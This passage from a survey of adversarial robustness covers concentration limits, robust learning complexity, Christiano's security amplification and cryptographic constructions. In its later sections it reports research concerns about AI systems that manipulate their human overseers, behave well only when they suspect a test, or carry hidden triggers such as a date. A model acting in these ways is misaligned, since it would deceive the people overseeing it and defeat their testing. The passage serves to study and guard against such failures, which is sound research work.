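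Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a way to estimate this limit from a dataset. Prescott and colleagues improved the method, and they estimate that for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, concentration would allow a classifier that makes some errors to withstand attack on more than 93% of inputs. The best model scores 75.28%, so concentration explains only a small part of its failures.

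That estimate is probably too optimistic, because it lets the errors lie anywhere. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that a realistic limit must also account for the labels. Prescott and colleagues also don't provide a classifier that reaches 93%.

The theorem for perfect classifiers has a similar weakness. If a class keeps each of 3,072 values within half of its range, its density is at least 2³⁰⁷², and the formula gives no information about changes smaller than about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two pictures of random noise. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their limit may not apply to highly concentrated classes, and they call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "an ill-posed one".

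Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class packs nearly all its probability into a tiny share of the space. An attacker can push pictures near the edge of the region labelled "cat" out of it, so a robust classifier needs most cat pictures to lie farther inside. In high dimensions, almost all the volume is close to the edge. For example, reducing the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball by 1% leaves about 4 parts in 100 trillion of its volume. The paper also proves that a robust classifier exists if every class is packed tightly enough and the regions they occupy are more than twice the attacker's budget apart.

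Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted a box around the pictures in each class to measure how tightly real classes are packed. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average box filled about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube of possible images. At higher resolutions the share was even smaller, and the theorem for perfect classifiers gave no information at realistic attack sizes. Part of this trend may come from the method, because at the highest resolution they had only slightly more pictures per class than dimensions, even counting rotated and cropped copies, which makes a box look thinner than it should.

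Yet attacks became easier as resolution rose. Fooling an adversarially trained network on 90% of the seed pictures took a typical change of about 4 steps out of 255 per value at 64 by 64 pixels, but only 1.7 at 400 by 400. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the networks' design is responsible.

Shafahi and colleagues proved that enlarging an image of a digit by repeating each pixel doesn't change how much an attacker must alter each pixel to defeat the best possible classifier. Ordinary networks nevertheless became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which gives some reason to suspect that the networks are at fault. The proof doesn't cover high-resolution photographs, because their extra pixels add detail. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise describes the sphere theorems as a warning about geometry, not a proof that robust image classifiers are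 impossible.

### Whether human vision is a counterexample

Bubeck and colleagues cite people as evidence that robust classifiers exist, as do Pal and colleagues. Both groups acknowledge that people make some mistakes, which matters because the theorems apply to any rule for labelling pictures, including a person's. If photographs were concentrated like normally distributed data and a person misread one in a million, most photographs would be close to one that the person misreads. So either photographs are not concentrated in this way, or people have failures that nobody has found.

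The measurements of CIFAR-10 favour the first explanation and don't depend on any assumption about people. But the Gaussian inequality can also be applied to people without any assumption about photographs. If a tester adds Gaussian noise to a single photograph, the noisy copies follow a Gaussian distribution. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a classifier, human or machine, gets 1% of the copies wrong, at least half the copies lie within 2.33σ of an error.

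Suppose a person consistently misreads a particular 1% of the noisy copies of a small photograph when σ is 0.2. Half of the copies then lie within 0.47 of one that the person misreads, which is an average change of about 2 steps out of 255 per pixel value. Most of the experiments on people used larger perturbations.

This conclusion may not hold, for two reasons. First, a person's answers vary from one viewing to the next, so the 1% may be occasional lapses spread over all the copies rather than a fixed set of pictures the person always misreads. Second, if the noise happens to make a cat look like a dog, careful viewers might agree that the picture shows a dog.

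Anyone who consistently misreads some noisy pictures must misread some that are close to pictures they read correctly. This is little evidence of failures near clear photographs, which people rarely misread when they have time to look. Human vision is therefore reasonable evidence that a classifier can be robust around clear photographs, but poor evidence that it can avoid failures entirely.

### Whether learning takes too much data

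A robust classifier may exist but require more examples to learn than anyone has. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that this can happen in a simple task with two classes. Each input has *d* values. One class is centred on a point θ, whose values are about 1 in size, and the other on −θ. Both have normal noise with a standard deviation σ proportional to $d^{1/4}$.

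A single labelled example is enough for a learner to classify 99% of new inputs correctly. The learner uses the example's values as weights when it sums a new input's values. Most of each weight is noise, but the noise largely cancels across many values. The part that comes from θ adds up to about *d*.

The noise doesn't cancel for an attacker, who can move every value by ε in the direction that its weight makes most harmful. This shifts the score by roughly εσ*d*, which exceeds *d* once ε is larger than 1/σ. Averaging *N* examples divides the noise in the weights by √*N*, so the learner needs

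$$\frac{\varepsilon\sigma d}{\sqrt N}<d,\qquad\text{or}\qquad N>\varepsilon^2\sigma^2\approx\varepsilon^2\sqrt d.$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no method can do much better. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, any learner's expected error under attack is close to one half. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the gap between the number of examples needed for ordinary and robust learning grows roughly as $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of values in the input. For a CIFAR-10 picture, $\sqrt d$ is about 55.

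How many extra examples robustness requires depends on the kind of data. In a second task, every value is either −1 or +1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer of the two needs only one example. MNIST digits are almost black and white, which may be why networks became robust on MNIST much sooner than on photographs.

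Results on photographs at the time fit this account. Schmidt and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks, but much of its robustness didn't carry over to new pictures. Under attack, it classified almost all its training pictures correctly but only 47% of new ones.

Bubeck and colleagues doubt that a shortage of data is the main obstacle. They proved that if a robust classifier exists within a finite set of candidates, the number of examples needed to find one grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. For the Gaussian task, the number of examples their method needs grows at most linearly with *d*.

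A newer result is more general. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, compare the number of examples that ordinary and robust learning need when the data may come from any source. They measure the complexity of a family of classifiers by its VC dimension *v*, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. If some classifier in the family has no failures, then the number of examples needed to reach a robust error of α with probability 1 − δ is proportional to

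$$\frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha}.$$

Ordinary learning has the same requirement, apart from a constant factor. The best earlier bound for robust learning could be exponentially larger.

For every possible subset of the training examples, their method finds the classifier in the family with the fewest robust errors on that subset. The final classifier takes a majority vote among these classifiers. The method shows how many examples are enough, but it isn't a practical way to train a large network, because finding the classifier with the fewest robust errors can be infeasible even for one subset.

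The two results are compatible because they compare robust learning with ordinary learning on different sources of data. Hanneke and Shaeiri consider the worst possible source, for which even ordinary learning needs many examples. Schmidt and colleagues chose a source for which ordinary learning needs unusually few. Nobody knows how much more data robust learning needs for photographs.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's result is for constant-in-the-ball failures. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, Gourdeau and colleagues proved that almost nothing is learnable from an arbitrary source, even if the attacker can change only one bit. Suppose two bits always match in the training data, and the true label depends on just one of them. A learner can't tell which one, however much data it gets from that source. If an attacker then changes one of the two bits so that they differ, the learner can only guess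 the label.

A weaker goal may also require less data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) studies classifiers that have to withstand most, but not all, changes within the budget. For some tasks, learning such a classifier takes no more examples than ordinary learning.

### Whether learning takes too much computation

Bubeck and colleagues designed a task in which a learner has enough data to find a robust classifier but not enough computation. The inputs look like Gaussian noise except in a few hidden directions, where the two classes follow different patterns. Those patterns match the Gaussian distribution in many of their statistics, so a learner that measures averages can hardly tell the classes apart. Anyone who knew the hidden directions could build a classifier that withstands large changes to the inputs. A simple linear classifier works well on unaltered inputs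 but fails after small changes.

Bubeck and colleagues proved that the task is hard for algorithms that learn from averages over the data instead of individual examples. Most common training methods, including gradient descent, are of this kind. To learn a robust classifier, such an algorithm would need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The proof doesn't cover every algorithm, but they believe the task is hard in general.

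A later task, also by Bubeck and others, uses cryptography. Each input starts with a bit that reveals the label, followed by a long string. In one class the string is truly random, and in the other it comes from a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output looks random to anyone without a secret key. An ordinary classifier reads the first bit. If an attacker sets that bit to 0 on every input, the classifier has to tell the two kinds of string apart, which the generator is designed to prevent.

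Someone with the key can solve the task efficiently, but only if the attacker changes very few bits. In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Akshay Degwekar, Preetum Nakkiran and Vinod Vaikuntanathan used error-correcting codes to design a task whose robust classifier tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, learning any useful robust classifier for this task is infeasible. They also designed tasks that have robust classifiers but no efficient ones.

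Since these tasks are artificial, Degwekar and colleagues asked whether natural ones could be hard for the same reason. They proved that if a task has an efficient robust classifier but learning one is infeasible, the task yields a one-way function, and therefore secret-key encryption. If the task also has certain natural properties, it yields a weak form of public-key encryption. Either developers can learn the robust classifier or cryptographers gain a new tool, which the researchers call a win-win result. They would find it very surprising if sorting images produced public-key encryption, so they suggest that robust classifiers for natural tasks are probably learnable.

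That optimism depends on a demanding definition of hardness, under which a task is hard only if a single efficient attacker can reduce every efficiently learned classifier to guessing. In white-box attacks on image classifiers, by contrast, the attacker designs each attack for one network. CIFAR-10 also doesn't seem hard in this sense, since the best model keeps about 75% accuracy under AutoAttack and guessing would give 10%. The result therefore doesn't show whether developers can close the gap between 75% and human performance.

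*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) provides more direct grounds for optimism, though only for normally distributed data. It considers classifiers for which the share of inputs within a distance *r* of the boundary between classes is at most *Kr*. An older method learns a classifier almost as accurate as the best of these, but tiny perturbations may change that classifier's answers. The new method learns a classifier that is also almost as accurate as the best, and the share of inputs within *r* of its boundary is at most a constant multiple of *Kr*.

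It does so by fitting a polynomial with one extra variable that represents the size of the attacker's change. A constraint on the polynomial's gradient makes it provide its own limits on how far an attacker could move the score, so the learner never has to search for the worst attack. When *Kr* is no larger than about the allowed excess error α, the running time is roughly

$$d^{\,K^2/\alpha^2},$$

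leaving out logarithmic factors in the exponent. This nearly matches the time needed to learn without robustness, so robustness adds little to the cost.

With 3,072 values, *K* = 1 and α = 0.1, the formula still gives about 10³⁴⁹ steps. Even the best classifier for such data has some inputs near its boundary. If two classes are equally common and a flat boundary divides them, about 8% of inputs lie within 0.1 of it. Lange and colleagues say that provable robustness for large modern systems is still far off.

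### Whether the right method is still missing

The two-spheres task shows that training can miss a robust classifier even when one exists. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network suited to the task, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients. The network has no errors if every coefficient lies within a certain range. All 500 were in that range after training on 50 million inputs. After training on only a million, the network made no errors on 20 million random inputs, but more than 300 coefficients were outside the range and attacks succeeded.

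They then started the network at a perfect solution and continued ordinary training. Within 1,000 steps, attacks began to work. The average loss kept falling while the worst-case loss rose, because the training minimized only the average. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that finds a nearly perfect robust classifier for the same task from a modest amount of data.

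Photographs may be similar. The estimates for CIFAR-10 allow for much better classifiers, and the best robust accuracy has risen from 45.8% in 2017 to 75.28%. But no theorem shows that a better method exists, because proving one would require a mathematical description of photographs, which nobody has.

The concentration theorems rule out zero failures for some distributions and budgets. On normally distributed data, for example, a classifier with any errors must have failures close to most inputs once the L2 budget is large enough. The theorems can't rule out human-level robustness, because a limit that holds for every classifier also holds for people. Even if such a limit applied to photographs, a machine could match people by making the same mistakes.

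Limits on learning could leave machines less robust than people, since a developer may be unable to find a classifier as good as the one in a person's head. So far, theorists have proved such limits only for tasks they designed, and nobody has shown that the limits apply to recognising objects in photographs.

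## Measuring robustness by how hard failures are to find

Even when nobody can show that a system has no bad inputs, a developer can ask how hard it is to find one. In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed measuring a policy's security by how hard it is to find an input on which it behaves badly, meaning it fails to do even roughly what we want. A policy is anything that turns inputs into actions, such as a classifier, a chatbot or a person answering questions. Christiano uses the term "security amplification" for the problem of using one policy to build another that is much harder to attack.

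### Why rarity is not enough

The obvious alternative is to measure how likely a random input is to cause a failure. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) estimates the proportion of inputs on which a network violates a stated property. This measure distinguishes a network with one failing input from one with billions, which a yes-or-no check for any violation can't do.

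Frequency is the right measure when nobody is looking for failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that when people query a language model billions of times a day, even rare bad behaviour will occur. At two billion queries a day, a one-in-a-billion failure happens about twice a day.

The frequency of failures is a poor guide to how easily an attacker can find one. Suppose one input in 2¹⁰⁰ causes a failure. Blind search at a trillion tries a second would take about 40 billion years on average to find one, but an attacker who can compute the model's gradients may find one in a few steps.

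Two systems can fail equally rarely even though one's failures are much easier to find. Suppose each system fails on exactly one string of 100 bits. If a system's output gives no hint about the string, an attacker can only guess. If the system also reports a score that rises with every correct bit, the attacker can flip one bit at a time, keep the flips that raise the score, and find the string within 101 queries.

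A policy can be hard to attack only if its failures are rare, because the test set attack finds common failures within a few tries. But a policy with rare failures may still be easy to attack.

### Multiplying the difficulty

How hard a failure is to find depends on the attacker, so no single number can measure it. One classifier might withstand a million black-box queries but fail after a single gradient step, while another resists gradient attacks but fails after a thousand queries, and neither is more secure overall. Christiano asks only that each round of improvement substantially increase some kind of difficulty. A round could meet this requirement by blocking one attack while leaving another as easy as before. A security claim therefore needs to specify the attacker, as cryptographers do by setting formal limits on the attacker's computation.

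Each round also has to multiply the difficulty of finding a bad input, rather than add a fixed amount. Suppose an attacker initially takes one hour to find one. After forty rounds, the search would take about a trillion times as long, or some 125 million years, if each round doubled the time, but only 41 hours if each round added an hour.

Each round increases the defender's computing time too. Christiano imagines starting with a policy that answers in a second and using it to build a more secure one that takes a day, or 86,400 times as long. Repeating this once from the slower policy would raise the time per answer to about 237 years. To avoid this, the developer trains a fast model to imitate the slow system after each round and starts the next round from that model.

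Christiano notes that security amplification removes only the vulnerabilities that came from the original human, and that training can introduce new ones. Most failures of image classifiers seem to come from training, since people rarely misread the same pictures. Even if security amplification worked perfectly, developers would need another defence against those failures.

### Whether people are secure enough to start from

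Amplification needs a starting policy that is already fairly secure. If random inputs often make that policy fail, Christiano expects amplification to be impossible. He proposes starting with human judgement, because he thinks people can't reliably exploit one another.

He distinguishes this kind of failure from occasional lapses. If three judges each make a random mistake one time in a million, independently of each other, a majority will be wrong only about three times in a trillion. But if a clever argument misleads one judge, it will probably mislead the other two, and adding more judges like them won't help.

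Christiano also sketches how to test a careful, well-briefed person. Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce 2 million. He guesses that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random questions would. A year of the ten people's work would then equal 20 million to 2 billion random questions. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions contain no attack, but unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ (roughly 2¹⁰⁰). He is unsure where in between attacks would appear.

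These figures are guesses, and they depend on who is searching for failures. In the experiments on human vision, replacing an ordinary guide network with a robust one greatly increased the share of answers that changed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, raises a similar worry about stronger attackers in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He imagines training a very capable system to win the approval of less intelligent people who have only a day to think, and he expects it to manipulate them because they "are not secure systems". Even if people are secure against other people, they may not be secure against a much better search.

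### Keeping the whole input from any one judge

Christiano's original method, called meta-execution, divides the work among many copies of the policy so that none of them receives the whole input. The copies exchange short messages that can contain pointers to other messages. For example, a copy checking whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b] can query other copies about each of these messages without opening any of the messages itself.

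In Christiano's simplest example, a policy fails badly whenever it reads, or even thinks of, the magic phrase "not playing solitaire". Nobody knows about this weakness, so nobody can write a filter for it. He wants the method to work anyway, because an attacker may be better than the defender at discovering such weaknesses.

When a message containing the phrase arrives, one copy receives only a pointer to a list of characters and has other copies split the list into words. Separate copies then read one word each and answer questions about it. Another copy works out the structure, perhaps that something lacks a certain property, with the property represented by a pointer. This way, the group might understand the sentence without any copy reading the three words together.

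The phrase could still turn up in the messages that the copies write to each other. To prevent an attacker from controlling those messages, the copies vary their wording at random. If a copy chose among ten wordings for each of three parts, any exact phrase would appear only one time in a thousand. A long computation would still produce it occasionally, but majority votes can handle those failures. The attacker has to create a situation in which the group often produces the phrase despite the random wording. Christiano expects this to be considerably harder, though he has not measured it. He concedes that the method can't help if the phrase is as common as "one more".

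The pieces that each copy reads may have to be very small. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸ two-word phrases, so testers who can check about 10⁸ inputs can test a copy on every two-word phrase, but not on every three-word phrase. If each pixel has 16 shades of grey, they can test every combination for at most six pixels.

Christiano tried a game similar to recognising a cat from six pixels at a time. Two players argue about what a picture shows, in front of a judge who can't see it. One might claim that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then defend that with a claim about the lines around one ear, and so on until the judge checks a single pixel. After three informal games, Christiano believed that an honest player could win quite easily. This is weak evidence, and the games tested whether the judge could reach the right answer, not how hard it would be for an attacker to find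 a picture that defeats the procedure.

### Why smaller questions might be safer

Christiano also gives a mathematical sketch of why splitting questions should help. Let μ(*Q*) be the probability that someone asked to write a question at random produces *Q*, and define its complexity as

$$k(Q)=-\log_2\mu(Q).$$

A question that comes up once in 2²⁷ tries has a complexity of 27 bits. He hopes that simple questions are safe, so that any attack on a single copy needs some minimum complexity.

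Suppose that half the time the writer makes up a question, splits it into *N* parts and outputs one of them at random. If *M* equally likely questions, each as probable as *Q*, share the part *Q′*, then

$$\mu(Q')\ge\frac{M}{2N}\,\mu(Q),\qquad\text{so}\qquad k(Q')\le k(Q)-\log_2\frac{M}{2N}.$$

The part is simpler than the whole question whenever *M*, the number of different questions that share the part, is greater than 2*N*, where *N* is the number of parts. With 16 parts, more than 32 questions have to share it. Asking when some event happened could be part of a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu, so it is hard to tell which question it came from.

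If the group keeps splitting a question until every piece is simpler than the simplest attack on one copy, no copy will fail, and any successful attack on the group will have to be more complex. A group made of such groups would raise the required complexity again. Christiano doubts that this is the right definition of complexity. The argument also assumes that every question can be split into simpler parts, and that the group behaves well as long as each copy does.

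### Arguments that pass every review

An attacker might also use a persuasive but false argument. Splitting up words does not prevent this, because someone eventually has to judge the reasoning. Christiano suggests having different copies check different steps, then having others review how the group reached its verdict.

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested part of this idea with claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Ratings based on the claims alone separated true from false no better than chance, while step-by-step evaluation did better. People can therefore catch some false arguments without seeing the whole argument. This result does not establish whether checking in pieces makes a convincing false argument harder to find.

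Some arguments might convince a person at every level of review. The person accepts the argument, reviews the reasoning that led them to accept it, finds that convincing too, and so on. Further rounds of amplification would then give no extra protection, because an attacker would only need to find one such argument. Christiano isn't sure that such an argument counts as an attack, since people would accept it for reasons they endorse on reflection. A human-referenced definition has the same problem, because it doesn't count a mistake as a failure if careful judges share it.

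### Whether safe parts make a safe system

Christiano later added a note to his proposal, saying that he still found the general approach plausible but that meta-execution clearly could not work on its own. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his wider plan for AI alignment was doomed. In the discussion, he said that an earlier comment by Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the plan, had forced him to lower his goals for security amplification.

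People know some things they can't explain in pieces. A translator, for example, uses a feel for both languages that works only on whole sentences, so the group loses that skill if each copy sees just a word or two. Christiano accepts the loss and suggests that the group could consult outside sources such as dictionaries or human translators. Dai replies that people's understanding of what a user wants may be just as hard to split up. Consulting outside experts would bring back the original dilemma, because questions small enough to protect the experts from attack would be too small to draw on what they know.

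Eric Langlois won $3,000 for a different objection, about the group as a whole. He argues that any group able to answer general questions is likely to be Turing complete, meaning that it can run any computer program if given a suitable input. Some input would then make the group run an attacker's program, even though each copy handles its own small message correctly.

Ordinary software has a similar weakness. In return-oriented programming, an attacker can't change a program's code but can influence the order in which fragments of it run, and can often use this to make harmless fragments carry out a harmful computation. Langlois adds a point from William Saunders, another entrant. A copy that sees only a fragment of the input may be unable to notice that the whole input looks malicious, so measures that protect each copy can leave the system less secure.

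Langlois gives good reasons to expect that bad inputs exist. These reasons don't show how hard those inputs are to find, which is what Christiano's definition measures. But attackers find such inputs for ordinary software, so a defender would need evidence that this system is different.

Yudkowsky makes the related point that good people who each carry out one step of a program they don't understand can't make the program good. Christiano agrees that well-behaved parts can produce a badly behaved whole, but replies that trouble comes from specific kinds of optimisation, such as searching for whatever scores highest on a flawed measure. He hopes to build capable groups that avoid these kinds of optimisation. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether people can break difficult thinking into pieces they understand, and Christiano proposes settling this with experiments.

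### Failures that nature can find

Developers usually estimate how hard failures are to find by doing the search themselves. In a 2018 essay on worst-case performance, Christiano explains why this can mislead them. Suppose finding the *N*th failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A tester who searches for a year, which is slightly less than 2²⁵ seconds, finds 24 failures and can train the system to avoid them. If ordinary use then amounts to a million times as much searching, users will find about 20 more.

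So failures have to be hard enough to find that no user, attacker or unusual event the system meets will trigger one, which is a stricter requirement than the tester not finding any. Christiano suggests giving the tester advantages that the outside world lacks. For example, the tester could study the network's internal workings, or change its internal values directly instead of looking for an input that produces them. These changes need limits, because a tester who can set the internal values to anything can make any system fail.

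Christiano also narrows the target by distinguishing benign failures from malign ones. A system fails benignly when it handles an unfamiliar situation incompetently, and malignly when it remains competent but works towards a goal that nobody intended. A classifier that labels a panda as a gibbon has failed benignly, and so has a car that misreads a stop sign, even if someone dies, because "benign" describes the cause rather than the harm. Christiano considers it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate every benign failure, but he hopes developers can eliminate malign ones.

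If he is right, a system could be acceptably safe without matching human perception. He also thinks malign failures may be easier to detect by examining a network's internals. Training makes a part of the network competent only if that part does something on the training data, so researchers may be able to observe its activity on that data before it causes harm.

However, the boundary is not always clear. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants and then searches for the plan that best satisfies its prediction. A small error in the prediction is only incompetence, but a powerful search will exploit the error and may produce a plan the person would hate.

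### Estimating the chance of a failure nobody has found

The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, has since returned to probability, but now measures it over the inputs that a particular searcher would try. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) treats a team of testers as a random process that produces inputs. If each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a catastrophic input, the team will need about a billion attempts. The difficulty of finding a failure therefore depends on how often it occurs among the inputs the team would try.

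The centre wants to estimate that chance without finding a single bad input. Suppose that a model behaves catastrophically only when 20 internal features are active together, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the chance is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{20}=10^{-40},$$

far too small to detect by sampling. The developer could then train the model to reduce the estimate. This could help against a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, because the estimate comes from the model's internal structure and doesn't require the tester to deceive it.

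The methods are still at an early stage. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) studies a simplified version of the problem, estimating how often a language model produces one particular word or word fragment. In 2024 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported that its approach had not yet beaten importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to cause a failure and then corrects for the oversampling. A later update, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a method that beats random sampling for a simple type of network, on average over random weights and with normally distributed inputs. Trained networks contain structure that random ones lack, and ARC doesn't yet have a complete way to account for it.

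The estimate also depends on choosing the right inputs. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The failure would be extremely rare in earlier tests and common once that year arrived. A model could also fail only when it sees the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve. Testers who can't solve the puzzle can't produce that input, however long they search, but the model will receive it once someone publishes the answer.

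## What cryptography and complexity theory say about hard-to-find failures

Cryptographers rely on systems that an attacker with enough time could break. To sign a message digitally, for example, the sender uses a secret key to compute a short string, which anyone can check with a matching public key. If signatures are 512 bits long, a forger could try all 2⁵¹² possible strings, about 10¹⁵⁴, until one passed the check. A forgery therefore exists for every message, and the scheme is secure because nobody knows how to find one in a feasible time.

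Cryptographers define feasible time in terms of a number *n*, the security parameter, which sets the length of the keys. An attacker is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. A scheme is secure if every efficient attacker's chance of success is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than 1/*n*ᵏ for every *k* as *n* grows. These guarantees rest on assumptions about which problems are hard, such as the assumption that one-way functions exist.

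### A definition of computational risk

In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Sanjam Garg, Somesh Jha, Saeed Mahloujifar and Mohammad Mahmoody define a similar guarantee for classifiers. They describe a game between a challenger and an attacker. The challenger trains a classifier *h* on random examples, draws a new input *x* with label *y*, and gives both to the attacker. The attacker can query *h* and draw more examples, then returns an input *x′*. The classifier may answer with a label or with the symbol ★, which means that it suspects tampering. An attacker who has changed the input wins if

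$$\mathrm{HD}(x,x')\le b,\qquad h(x')\neq y,\qquad h(x')\neq\star,$$

where the Hamming distance HD counts the positions at which two inputs differ. An attacker who returns *x* unchanged wins if *h*(*x*) ≠ *y*. A classifier that raised the alarm on everything would therefore lose every time.

The risk against attackers of size *s* (the number of logic gates they use) is the highest winning probability that any of them can reach:

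$$R_{b,s}(h)=\sup_{|A|\le s}\Pr[A\text{ wins}].$$

A classifier has computational risk at most *R* if this probability exceeds *R* by no more than a negligible amount for every *s* that grows polynomially with *n*. If *s* is unlimited, the same definition gives the information-theoretic risk. The difference between the two risks is the protection that comes only from the difficulty of the search.

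### A classifier that only an unlimited attacker can fool

Garg and colleagues proved that this difference can be large. They start with any classifier *h* that gets a small share α of ordinary inputs wrong but that small changes could fool on a much larger share β. They then alter the task so that every input carries its own verification data:

1. The data source draws an ordinary input *x* with label *y*.
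2. It generates a new pair of keys and signs *x* with the signing key.
3. It encodes the public key with an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy to recover the key even after someone alters a fixed share of the encoded bits.
4. It outputs *x*, the signature and the encoded key as a single input, still with the label *y*.
5. The new classifier decodes the key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it returns *h*(*x*), and otherwise it returns ★.

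If an attacker changes *x* and leaves the signature alone, the check fails. Changing only the signature achieves nothing, because *h* still receives the same *x*. The attacker could sign the altered input with a new key pair, but replacing the public key would change more of the encoded bits than the budget allows. That leaves forging a signature under the original key, which no efficient attacker can do.

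Suppose *x* is a small photograph of 24,576 bits, the signature has 512 bits, and the encoded key has a million bits. The code can correct errors in 5% of the key's bits. An attacker who may change 50,000 bits could replace the entire photograph and signature but not the key, so the computational risk stays at about α. An attacker with unlimited computing power needs far fewer changes. They can find the small change that fools *h*, then try every signature until they find a valid one, which alters at most 512 more bits, so the information-theoretic risk is at least β.

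The classifier contains no secret, so reading its code doesn't help an efficient attacker. This makes the protection much sounder than a masked gradient.

Some systems, such as a car approaching a traffic sign, can't refuse to answer. For these, Garg and colleagues built a second task in which the label is 1 if the input contains a valid signature and 0 otherwise. Each input repeats its signature *n* times, and the classifier answers 1 if any copy is valid. Changing a 1 to a 0 requires spoiling every copy, which exceeds the attacker's budget, and changing a 0 to a 1 requires a forgery, so the computational risk is negligible. An attacker with unlimited computing power can forge one copy on every input labelled 0, which is half of them, so the information-theoretic risk is 1/2. Unlike the first construction, this one can't protect an existing classifier, because the signature determines the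 label.

### Why the gap requires hard problems

Garg and colleagues also proved a converse, that any sizeable gap between the two risks implies that NP contains hard problems. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, even if they are slow to find. Searching for a bad input is such a problem, since anyone can check a candidate by running the classifier and counting the changes.

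Suppose bad inputs exist for 30% of test examples, but efficient attackers can find them for only 10%. Consider a puzzle that is solved by finding bad inputs for 200 out of 1,000 test examples. The puzzle almost always has a solution, because bad inputs exist for about 300 of the examples, but an efficient attacker would expect to find them for only about 100. Combining many such puzzles makes an efficient attacker's chance of solving them all negligible. This gives an efficient way to generate problems that almost always have a solution but that efficient algorithms almost never solve, so NP is hard on average. The proof requires a data source that can be sampled efficiently and a gap between the two rates that doesn't shrink too quickly as *n* grows.

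Average-case hardness is a stronger condition than P ≠ NP, which requires only that every efficient algorithm fail on some instances of an NP problem, however rare. If NP were easy on average, efficient attackers would succeed about as often as unlimited ones, and a classifier could be safe only by having few bad inputs. Garg and colleagues leave open whether the gap between the two kinds of attacker also implies one-way functions, which require a way to generate a hard problem together with its solution, because the puzzles above come without solutions.

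### What this means for photographs

The construction depends on signatures, which photographs don't come with. The original classifier *h* is as easy to fool as before, and all the protection comes from the added data.

A camera could sign each photograph as it takes it, so that a classifier could refuse files that were changed later. But an attacker could alter the scene, or photograph a print of an altered picture, and the camera would sign the result. The classifier would also refuse any photograph that someone had merely cropped or compressed. People can still read such pictures, so these refusals count as failures under a human-referenced definition.

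The game also requires the attacker to stay close to an input that the challenger chose. Since anyone can generate keys in this construction, an attacker free to submit any input could alter a picture, sign it with new keys and pass the check. Gilmer and colleagues found that many real attackers have this freedom. To prevent this attack, a real system would have to accept only keys that belong to known cameras.

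The construction therefore shows that computational robustness is possible, but gives little reason to expect it in image classifiers. For an ordinary network, a gradient search finds failures next to almost every picture, so those failures are not hard to find. It is less clear whether robust networks have hard-to-find failures near pictures where attacks fail and no certificate applies. Garg and colleagues suggest developing certificates that guarantee robustness only against efficient attackers, which might apply to more pictures than today's certificates. They leave open whether natural tasks such as image classification can have more computational than information-theoretic robustness.

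### Efficient attacks from concentration

The concentration theorems prove that errors lie close to most inputs for some data sources, but not that an attacker could find them. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, proved that an efficient attacker can find them if the source draws each of an input's *n* values independently, which makes it a product distribution. If a classifier is wrong on a share μ of inputs, their attacker raises its error rate to ρ while changing, on average, at most

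$$\frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{n\ln\frac{2}{1-\rho}}$$

of the values, each by any amount. With 150,528 values and an error rate of 10%, the attacker can reach 99% by changing about 17,900 values, or 12% of them. With an error rate of 1%, the formula gives more values than the input has, so it says nothing.

The attacker works through the values in order and tracks the probability that the classifier would get the input wrong if the source redrew all the later values at random. It estimates this probability by drawing many such completions and comparing the classifier's answers with the true labels. If some setting of the current value would raise the probability by a fixed amount, about 1/√*n*, the attacker chooses it. It also replaces any value that would lower the probability too much, and leaves the rest alone. The small shifts from the untouched values mostly cancel, while each deliberate change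 raises the probability, so about √*n* changes are enough.

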